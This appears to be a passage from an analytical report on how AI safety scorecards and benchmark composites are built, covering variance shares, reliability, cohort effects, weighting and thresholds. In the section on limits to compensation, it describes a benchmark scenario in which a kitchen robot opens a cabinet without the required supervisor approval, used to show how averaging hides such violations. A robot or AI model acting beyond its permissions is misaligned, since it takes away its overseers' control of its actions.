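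Stelling and colleagues reviewed and discussed SaferAI's scores until disagreements were minimal. They published only the agreed scores, which don't show how closely independent scorers would have agreed. One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, so that person's general impression of a company could also have raised the correlations between them. This doesn't appear to have been the main influence, since treatment correlates more strongly with governance, which someone else scored, than with identification or analysis.

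### Who is in the cohort

The shares depend on which companies are scored, even if the scores are perfectly reliable. Six companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but did not, and SaferAI leaves them out. Including them with zero on every dimension would change the shares from 20%, 17%, 31% and 32% to 21%, 20%, 28% and 30%. Either cohort is defensible, depending on whether the scorecard is meant to compare published frameworks or the companies that made the promise.

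The Future of Life Institute's cohort also depends on rules that have little to do with safety. The institute selects companies partly by their models' positions on a capability leaderboard and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

Reliability also depends on the mix of models in the cohort. If the error variance is 4, reliability is 0.96 for a varied group of models whose true scores have a variance of 100, but 0.69 for a group of similar models whose true scores have a variance of 9. A publisher can therefore make a test look more reliable by adding very weak models, without making it better at separating the strong ones.

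Rescaling can also make a composite depend on the cohort. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) combines benchmarks into a capability score, which it uses alongside its tests of dangerous behaviour. It applies min-max scaling to each benchmark, so the best and worst results in the cohort determine the scale for every other model.

On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, scores run from 54.2 to 91.8, a range of 37.6 points. The two lowest belong to the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing them cuts the range to 14.5 points and makes every remaining gap 2.6 times as large. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, removing the same two models reduces the range only from 80 points to 76.7, so the remaining gaps hardly change.

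An equal average of these two benchmarks shows the consequences. (The full score contains more benchmarks, and some models appear twice because the laboratory tested them with and without extended reasoning.)

| | With the two small models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| BBH's variance share, percentages as measured | 20% | 9% |
| BBH's variance share, after min-max scaling | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B's scaled average | 0.70 | 0.39 |
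| Qwen3-32B's scaled average, without extended reasoning | 0.62 | 0.53 |

On the original percentages, adding the small models more than doubles BBH's share, because they do very badly on it. Min-max scaling nearly removes this effect, but only by shrinking the gaps between the other models on BBH. As a result, QwQ-32B is ahead of Qwen3-32B when the small models are included and behind when they are not, so stable variance shares don't guarantee stable comparisons. Fixed endpoints, such as 0 and 100, would keep the comparison between two models independent of the rest of the cohort, but the variance shares would still depend on which models are included.

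### What publishers would need to release

The most useful addition to a company scorecard would be each reviewer's grades from before any discussion, with names removed. If reviewers grade several companies in several domains, these grades show how much the reviewers disagree and whether their errors carry over between domains. A publisher that promised reviewers confidentiality could instead release the two variance grids, one for true scores and one for errors, along with the number of reviewers per domain. The Future of Life Institute would also need to publish unrounded domain scores. SaferAI could have a second researcher independently score a sample of the frameworks and publish both sets of scores.

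Averages alone can't separate true variance from error, so the publisher of a benchmark composite would need to release results for each question from several runs, including some with a different judge and a different prompt format. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released data for individual questions, which others could use to estimate the reliability of the eight benchmarks in their study.

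To compare editions, outsiders also need the exact model versions, the endpoints used for scaling and the rules for choosing the cohort. Publishers could rescore a few unchanged models or old company documents in each edition. Any change in those scores would show that the measurement had changed.

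## Whether different weights change the ranking

A reader who disagrees with a scorecard's weights can test whether they matter by changing them, recalculating the scores and checking whether any companies or models change rank. Dividing the variance, by contrast, keeps the published weights and is used to find where the gaps between scores come from. Older research suggests that changing the weights should hardly change the ranking.

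### The classical result

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated indicators, almost any two weighted sums of them are nearly perfectly correlated. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives the conditions that a higher value must be better on every indicator and that the indicators must correlate positively with one another.

The reason is easiest to see for standardised indicators that all have the same correlation r with one another. If two sets of weights, w and v, each add up to 1, then

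- the covariance of the two composites is r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢvᵢ
- their variances are r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢ² and r + (1 − r) Σ vᵢ²

With many indicators and no dominant weight, all three sums are close to zero. The covariance and both variances are then close to r, so the correlation between the composites is close to 1. If r is zero, only the sums are left, and the correlation need not be close to 1.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example with two uncorrelated indicators, X and Y, in which the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. With twenty such indicators, and two scores that each double the weight of a different half, it is 0.99. But if X and Y have a correlation of −0.7, about what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between tests of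 refusal and of answering harmless requests, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.23. The classical result that different weights barely change the ranking therefore can't be relied on for a score that combines such tests.

Dawes and Wainer were mainly interested in predicting an outcome. One of Dawes's examples is predicting the first-year grades of psychology graduate students from ten variables. He and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only their signs. The resulting composites had an average correlation of 0.51 with the grades, compared with 0.60 for equal weights and 0.69 for the best possible weights.

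Wainer also estimated how much predictive accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of the best ones. If the best weights for k uncorrelated predictors are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, he calculated that using 0.5 for all of them reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained by less than k/96 on average. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared distance from the middle of that range is 1/48. For three predictors, the loss is about 6% of the variance, which is still modest.

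*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies Wilks's theorem to rankings and concludes that weights usually have little effect on rank order. If six standardised benchmarks all had correlations of 0.7 with one another, a composite with typical random weights would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the equally weighted one. The top few models could still easily change places, because the correlation describes the cohort as a whole.

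### Ten thousand weightings of a leaderboard

Sha and Zhao tested whether different weights change the ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six capability benchmarks are all positively correlated with one another across the full set of 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 100%, and repeated this with different amounts of variation in the weights. The standard deviations below follow from the distributions they used.

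| How the weights varied | Standard deviation of each weight, in percentage points | Draws in which the top model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 5 | 12% |
| Moderately | 7 | 19% |
| All sets of weights equally likely | 14 | 38% |
| Most of the weight on a few benchmarks | 29 | 63% |

When all sets of weights were equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranks only 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so it could lose first place under any weighting that favours mathematics.

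Wilks's theorem still describes most of the leaderboard. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, which nearly duplicates another benchmark, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one. Tau is the proportion of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Weights can therefore matter a great deal for identifying the best model even when they matter little for sorting thousands of models into rough tiers.

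### Milder tests

Rankings were much more stable in two benchmarks of AI agents. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online shop. Its score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability in handling orders and returns, and 10% to continuity, which means staying on the job throughout. Lowering business results to 50% and raising reliability to 40% made only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol trade places, and counting business results alone left the ranking unchanged.

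No other choice of positive weights could have changed the ranking much either. All seven models have a perfect continuity score, so only business and reliability affect the ranking. Those two indicators put 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order, and these pairs keep that order whatever the weights. The exception is Gemini and GPT, because Gemini does better on business and GPT on reliability. They tie when reliability has slightly more than half the weight of business.

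The weights matter more for the benchmark's comparison with people. Human experts score 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores 0.700. The humans are more reliable but slightly worse at business, so DeepSeek would score higher than them if only business counted. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested the order of the models under other weights but did not include the humans.

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models take part in psychology experiments through a web browser. Three alternative weightings left the order unchanged, which isn't surprising, because each model is at least eight points from the next and two of the alternatives move no weight by more than ten percentage points. The choice of sessions had a bigger effect than the weights. The third and fourth models traded places under the published weights when the researchers averaged only the sessions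 with enough data to measure human-like behaviour.

Using more random weightings doesn't make a test more demanding if the weights hardly change. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) uses 10,000 draws but keeps each weight within five percentage points of its original value. The five industries it compares shift by an average of 0.19 places. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the digital resources available for each language, multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The average rank correlation with the original order is 0.989 across 4,559 languages.

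Summary statistics can also hide changes among systems with similar scores. Switching *ABAQUS* to equal weights gives a rank correlation of 0.959 overall but only 0.220 within one band of scores. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how language models adjust the way they express certainty, reports a Kendall's tau of 0.929 between its ranking and an equally weighted one. The same four models lead under every composite tested, but the order of the top three depends on the weights.

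Qin and colleagues recommend that future users of their robot governance benchmark compare at least three sets of weights and report any reversals in the ranking. They suggest that the choice of weights is not critical if the ranking stays the same. Three sets are too few to support that conclusion, unless each system scores at least as well as the one ranked below it on every indicator.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on SaferAI's scorecard

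On SaferAI's scorecard, where the four dimensions have equal weights, Anthropic scores 34.25 and OpenAI 33.25 before rounding. Stelling and colleagues' dimension scores show what this lead consists of:

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Anthropic's lead | −6 | −7 | 3 | 14 |

Suppose a reader thinks that finding and measuring risks should count for more, and raises the weights of identification and analysis from 25% to 30% each while lowering treatment and governance from 25% to 20% each. Anthropic's score becomes 0.3 × (26 + 21) + 0.2 × (41 + 49) = 32.1, and OpenAI's becomes 0.3 × (32 + 28) + 0.2 × (38 + 35) = 32.6, so OpenAI takes the lead. The two companies tie when each weight changes by 3.3 percentage points instead of five.

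Not every change of this size reverses the order. If all weightings within a given range are equally likely, the probability that OpenAI comes first is

| Range allowed for each weight | Probability that OpenAI comes first |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 2.5% |
| 15% to 35% | 20% |
| 0% to 100% | 43% |

A publisher who tested only the first range could call Anthropic's lead robust, but over the last range that lead is only slightly more likely than not. The first range includes the weights of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% that put OpenAI first, but few other weightings in it favour identification and analysis strongly enough to do so. The appropriate range depends on how much informed people disagree about the dimensions' importance. This can't be determined from the scores, but a survey of experts could help to establish it.

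For each of the other ten companies, either Anthropic or OpenAI scores at least as high on all four dimensions, so no positive weights can put any of them first. Dawes describes a similar case, Denver's choice of police ammunition. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and risk of harm, so any weighting would have selected one of those eight. Across SaferAI's scorecard, 33 of the 66 pairs of companies keep their order under any positive weights, a much smaller proportion than in StoreBench.

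The answer is clearer for the same two companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. Anthropic's letter grade equals or exceeds OpenAI's in all six domains, so no reweighting of those grades would put OpenAI ahead. The two scorecards disagree because they differ in what they measure and how they grade it, so adjusting the second scorecard's weights would not resolve the disagreement.

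SaferAI's one-point gap also depends on which governance score is used for OpenAI. The detailed results list 39 instead of 35, a difference that alone would erase Anthropic's lead under equal weights.

### Large shares and near-ties

An indicator can account for most of the variance without its weight having much effect on the ranking. In StoreBench, the business component accounts for 87% of the variance among the seven models, according to a new calculation from their published component scores. But if Raghuvanshi and colleagues dropped it and ranked the models on reliability and continuity alone, only Gemini and GPT would trade places. Reliability accounts for only 13% of the variance, but it puts the other five models in the same order as business does.

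The arithmetic of a single pair shows what matters instead. Let g be the leader's overall lead and d its lead on one indicator. If a publisher takes a fraction t of the weight from every indicator and gives it all to this one, the overall lead becomes

(1 − t)g + td

Increasing an indicator's weight can therefore reverse the order only if the leader is behind on that indicator (d is negative). The companies tie when t = g / (g − d), so the smaller the overall lead g, the less weight has to move. The formula does not include the indicator's variance share.

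For Anthropic and OpenAI, g is 1 and d is −7 on analysis, so t is one eighth. Raising the weight on analysis from 25% to just over 34% would put OpenAI first, although analysis has the smallest variance share on the scorecard, at 17%. Treatment and governance have similar variance shares, 31% and 32%, but changing their weights affects the ranking differently because Anthropic leads by only three points on treatment and by 14 on governance. SaferAI could remove treatment entirely and Anthropic would still lead, while cutting governance's weight from 25% to 19% would put OpenAI first.

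A change of weights can therefore reverse a near-tie when the two systems have different strengths. If Anthropic were one point ahead on every dimension, its overall lead would still be one point, but no change of weights could reverse it. Variance shares depend most on the widest gaps in the cohort, while reversals are most likely where the gaps are narrowest, so the two calculations can easily highlight different indicators.

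### Varying every choice at once

Weights are only one of the choices behind a composite. In 2005, Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out a general method for testing several choices together. The analyst lists reasonable options for each uncertain choice, such as which indicators to include, how to rescale them, how to weight them, and whether to combine them with an ordinary or a geometric average. A computer then picks one option for each choice at random, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. This step, called uncertainty analysis, gives each company or country a distribution of ranks instead of a single rank.

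A second step, sensitivity analysis, estimates which choices cause the variation in a result, such as one company's rank or the average number of places companies move. One measure is the correlation ratio, applied here to choices instead of indicators. A related measure also counts interactions between choices, such as when the weights matter much more under one method of rescaling than under another.

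Testing the choices together is useful because the weights may not matter most. In *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, the rank correlation with the original ranking stays above 0.99 when the two largest weights change by five percentage points. Switching to a geometric average, which penalises uneven scores, drops Italy from 24th to 29th. Italy scores 55 on its research environment but only 5 on professional readiness.

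A pre-audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) varied the weights, the structure of the index and the type of average. These choices mattered most for a few countries, particularly in the middle of the table. But middle ranks tend to look unstable in any such test, because systems in first or last place can move in only one direction. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), which scores methods for making AI models more efficient, checked for this by repeating its own test on randomly generated scores. The expected instability was 33–36% at the top rank, 70–78% in the middle and 28–29% at the bottom, close to the pattern in the real scores. A stable first place is therefore weak evidence of a reliable lead unless it is clearly more stable than it would be with random scores.

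## Whether variance shares should decide how a safety score is built

A publisher who finds that an indicator's variance share differs from its weight could change the weight, print the share beside it, or do nothing. The right choice depends mostly on what the publisher wants the weight to determine.

### Importance, contribution or exchange rate

Beauducel and Kock argue that if a publisher has justified the weights in advance, on theoretical or practical grounds, it is hard to see why the data should then alter them. This principle is reasonable, but by itself it doesn't favour their method over an ordinary weighted average. Their formula keeps the indicators' relative correlations with the total fixed by recalculating the multipliers from the data, which sometimes makes a multiplier negative. An ordinary average keeps the multipliers fixed and lets the relative correlations vary. The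 principle therefore helps us choose between the methods only if we know whether the publisher justified the multipliers or the relative correlations.

For the investment funds that Beauducel and Kock discuss, each asset's contribution to variance often matters more than its nominal weight. They note that a fund with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds may divide its risk quite differently. A fund's variance measures how much its returns fluctuate. Investors want to limit that fluctuation, so it makes sense for them to decide how much of it each asset contributes. The variance of a safety score measures the spread between companies, and a publisher has no obvious reason to want a quarter of that spread to come from governance. The case for setting variance shares is stronger when a ranking is used to fill a fixed number of places, which safety scorecards don't do. For example, a university that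 admits the top 100 applicants may well want each exam to have a set influence on who gets in.

Munda and Nardo think the error is reading weights as importance at all. The weights in a sum are exchange rates, so they have to change when the units change. Importance, as they understand it, belongs to the indicator itself, so people can consider protecting species more important than income however the two are measured.

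By this standard, variance shares don't measure importance either. They change when the publisher rescales an indicator or when a company joins the cohort. Replacing nominal weights with variance shares would therefore not correct the error that Munda and Nardo describe.

For publishers who keep the weighted sum, they recommend asking experts directly for exchange rates between indicators. The publisher describes two companies that differ on only two indicators, then adjusts one of the scores until the expert considers the companies equally good. If a gain of 20 points on governance makes up for a loss of 10 on risk treatment, risk treatment must have twice the weight. Each comparison gives one equation, and requiring the weights to add up to 100% gives one more. SaferAI's four dimensions would therefore need three comparisons, and its 65 criteria would need 64.

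These questions are harder to answer than "How important is this?", but they make clear what a set of weights implies. In SaferAI's formula, a board risk committee has 2.5% of the weight and searching for unknown risks has 5%, so a company that gains full marks for the first and loses half the marks for the second keeps the same total. Stelling and colleagues set these weights by judging how important each criterion is, so they may never have considered that trade-off.

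Munda and Nardo add that the method works only if the scores are free of uncertainty and equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts. Letter grades and SaferAI's seven scoring levels probably meet neither condition, so even carefully chosen exchange rates would be approximate.

### Equal weights as a default

Qin and colleagues defend equal weights as a neutral default because they favour no dimension in advance, but how much weight each indicator gets depends on how the designers group the indicators. The robot benchmark has 18 metrics in four families, and it weights the families equally and the metrics within each family equally. The rate of unauthorised actions is one of three metrics in its family, so it has 8.3% of the total weight. The completeness of audit records is one of six, so it has 4.2%. If all 18 metrics had equal weights instead, the family that covers accountability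 would have 33% of the weight and the one that covers unauthorised actions would have 17%.

Equal weights are a reasonable choice when nobody can defend a better set, but they need a justification like any other weights. Besides appealing to the neutrality of equal weights, Qin and colleagues want evaluators to report the separate scores beside the total, and they let experts define other weightings, such as one that emphasises permissions and recovery for robots in safety-critical work.

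### Publishing the gap

Paruolo and colleagues want publishers to measure the gap between weights and influence, and list four possible responses. A publisher can tell users how influential each indicator is and stop presenting the weights as measures of importance. It can decline to combine components that conflict. It can switch to a formula in which strengths offset weaknesses less. Or it can try several sets of weights and choose the one with the smallest gap.

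Disclosing variance shares has few drawbacks, since a scorecard would need only one more column. Choosing nominal weights to minimise their gap from the variance shares is harder to defend, because the trade-offs between components would then depend on the cohort being scored. A gap isn't necessarily a mistake. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights in a linear formula as measures of substitution between components, and a publisher who chose them for that purpose has no reason to expect them to match any measure of influence.

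Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the data a more limited role. They recommend using correlations to decide which abilities to report separately and whether a new benchmark measures anything that existing ones don't, but they expect evaluators to justify the weights in any total score. This seems the most defensible position for model benchmarks, because correlations can show that two tests overlap but not how much either should count.

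### What one more point is worth

Scorecards are also meant to change behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes its index will create reputational pressure to offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

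Under a fixed formula, each extra point on an indicator raises the total by that indicator's nominal weight, whatever its variance share. On SaferAI's scorecard, audit and the search for unknown risks each have a weight of 5%, but their variance shares are 9% and 0%. A company that gains 50 points on either one raises its total by 2.5 points. OpenAI scores 0% on the search for unknown risks and is one point behind Anthropic overall. Raising that score to 25% would add 1.25 points and put OpenAI first, even though the indicator accounts for none of the variance.

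Companies also consider how hard the points are to get. A wide spread of marks suggests that the points are attainable, because some companies have scored well. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that one company's commitment is evidence against claims that such a commitment is impractical. But they also warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation. SaferAI scores the text of a framework, and promising an audit is easier than carrying one out. A variance share can't show which marks are easy to earn in this way.

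Paruolo and colleagues suggest that correlation ratios could help a country or university decide which indicators to improve. In the toy score of three models, truthfulness has the highest possible ratio, but one more point on it adds only half as much to a model's total as one more point on refusing harmful requests. The advice would work only if making a model more truthful also improved its other results, which we can't establish by comparing models.

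The incentives are different if the publisher rescales the indicators to each cohort. Under min-max scaling, one point in the original units adds the indicator's weight divided by its range to the total, so a point adds most where the systems are close together. A system at either end of the range can also move the endpoints. If model B, the most truthful in the toy data, improves from 62 to 66, its scaled score stays at 1 and its total doesn't change. B's lead over model A grows only because A's scaled truthfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers A's total by about 6 points out of 100.

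Under standardisation, one more point on an indicator adds roughly the indicator's weight divided by its standard deviation to a company's composite score. The actual gain is smaller because the company's improvement also changes the average and the standard deviation. In a cohort of nine, a company at the average gains 89% of that amount, and a company two standard deviations above it gains only 39%. If the publisher also recalculates the weights from the correlations, one company's results can change how much a point on every indicator adds to the score.

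Spread therefore affects incentives when scores depend on the cohort, but the variance share still doesn't measure those incentives, because it also depends on correlations. Neither company scorecard rescales its scores to the cohort, but a company can't work out exactly how much an individual indicator counts in the Future of Life Institute's index, because the indicators have no fixed weights.

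### Safeguards that every company has or lacks

A publisher could use variance shares to set weights in two opposite ways. In the Future of Life Institute's index, existential safety has a sixth of the weight but only 11% of the variance. To give every domain a sixth of the variance, the publisher would have to raise existential safety's weight to about 25%. A publisher who treated the variance share as the domain's true importance would instead lower the weight to 11%. Neither weight is based on how dangerous it is for companies to be unprepared for extreme risks.

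Weighting by variance share would give the most weight to the measures on which companies differ most, even if other measures cover more severe problems. Suppose that companies differ widely in how openly they publish their models' instructions, but all get the same low score for protecting the models from theft. Publishing instructions would get a large weight and protection from theft would get none, although a theft could do far more harm.

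What companies disclose also limits what a scorecard can measure. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft, because companies rarely publish this. It focuses on indicators where it can identify meaningful differences. That is a sensible way to collect evidence, but a practice left out of the index has no variance share, however much companies differ on it.

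Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had good reason to drop test questions on which every model got the same result, since they were comparing models. But a regulator would want to know if every model gave dangerous instructions in response to the same question.

An indicator on which all companies get the same result can't help a customer who must pick one of them by weighted total, since it adds the same amount to each score. But it can inform other decisions. A hospital could decide that none of the models is safe enough for a particular task, or require a doctor to check every answer. If all the companies lack a safeguard, a regulator could require them to introduce it. The results may also change, and keeping the indicator in the scorecard rewards the first company to improve.

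### Limits on compensation

A weighted average lets a good result on one indicator make up for a bad result on any other. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water. Qin and colleagues say that governance failures should be "penalized, not averaged away", but their overall score is an average.

They describe a kitchen robot that has to fetch a mug and may not open a cabinet without a supervisor's approval. It can't see the mug, opens the cabinet without asking, and completes the task. This earns it 0.58 for staying within its permissions. Its audit record is also incomplete, which limits its accountability score to 0.93. Suppose it gets full marks for everything else, and compare it with a hypothetical second robot that always respects its permissions but gets 0.80 in the other three families:

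| | Robot that opened the cabinet | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within permissions | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Recovering from failures | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Staying safe after upgrades | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accountability | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | **0.88** | **0.85** |
| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Families in which it does better | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The robot that broke the rule ranks first by average score, and a reader who saw only the 0.88 could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

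A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The exchange rate between two scores then depends on their levels, because a one-point gain raises the mean more where a system is weak. For the first robot, a small gain on permissions would make up for a loss 1.7 times as large on recovery. Using the geometric mean narrows the gap between the robots but doesn't reverse their order.

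Using a geometric mean of the four dimensions on SaferAI's scorecard reverses the order of the top two companies, putting OpenAI (33.0) ahead of Anthropic (32.4) because OpenAI's results are more even. A geometric mean can also be too severe, since a single zero makes the whole score zero. If an F counts as zero, six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would score zero overall because of existential safety alone. The publisher could set a small minimum value instead, but that value would strongly affect the results.

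Another approach is to compare two systems at a time and add up the weights of the indicators on which each one does better, ignoring the size of the difference. Munda and Nardo conclude that a publisher who wants weights to express importance has to use a rule of this kind. They recommend rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, under which a system that beats every other in these comparisons must come first. These rules work with letter grades because they use only the order of the grades.

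These rules also have drawbacks. They discard information by ignoring the size of a difference, and their results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. On SaferAI's four equally weighted dimensions, Anthropic and OpenAI each lead on two, so they tie. In the kitchen example, the robot that opened the cabinet wins by three families to one. Munda and Nardo call such rules non-compensatory because a large lead on one indicator can't make up for losses on others, but a system that fails critically on one indicator can still win by leading on enough of the others.

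A minimum threshold prevents this. If a robot must score at least 0.75 in every family, the one that opened the cabinet fails, however well it does elsewhere. AI companies already use separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists examples such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and replicating autonomously. The policies call for stronger security and safeguards when a model approaches any one threshold, even if it is far below the others.

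Thresholds are hard to set. Only OpenAI would meet a minimum of 25% on each SaferAI dimension, since Anthropic scores 21% on risk analysis. No company would meet a minimum of 50%. A publisher can't determine from the scores which level is adequate, and a small measurement error can change whether a company near the threshold passes. Thresholds also give no credit for improvement beyond the minimum, though a publisher could average each passing company's dimension scores.

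How much compensation to allow depends on how the safeguards work together. If a company needs all of them, its weakest one matters most and a minimum makes sense. If one can replace another, the publisher can count only the stronger. Stelling and colleagues do this when they give full credit to a company that has outside experts carry out rigorous evaluations instead of doing them itself.

Publishing a profile of separate scores avoids combining them. Readers would see the 0.58 immediately, just as they can see Anthropic's D+ for existential safety beside its overall C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. Profiles are especially useful when good results on one test tend to go with bad results on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between scores on TruthfulQA and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests refusal of harmful requests. With a profile,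 though, readers have to weigh the scores themselves, and some will just count the good grades.

### Suitable and unsuitable uses

Variance shares can help a publisher find duplication. If several tests of refusal together account for most of the variance, the publisher should check whether they measure the same behaviour. A test can also have a large share just because its results vary widely, so the publisher should read the shares alongside the correlations.

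Variance shares can also be used to test a publisher's claims about its weights. If a publisher claims that governance determines a quarter of the differences between companies' scores, governance's variance share is the right figure to compare with that claim. The formula is enough to confirm a claim that one point on governance adds a quarter of a point to the total.

The most natural use of variance shares is probably to explain the gaps in a published ranking. For the gap between just two companies, multiplying their difference on each indicator by that indicator's weight is simpler.

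Variance shares are a poor guide to priorities. A company deciding what to improve needs to know how much harm each change would prevent and how much it would cost. If the company also cares about its score, it needs to know the nominal weights. A regulator looking for weaknesses across the industry should start with the levels of the scores, since the worst weaknesses may be ones that all companies share.

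Variance shares also cannot help certify that a company or model is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that even the index's overall scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains the right commitments, not whether they are well designed, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Certification would require evidence that each critical safeguard works, and adjusting the weights to match the variance shares would not provide that evidence.
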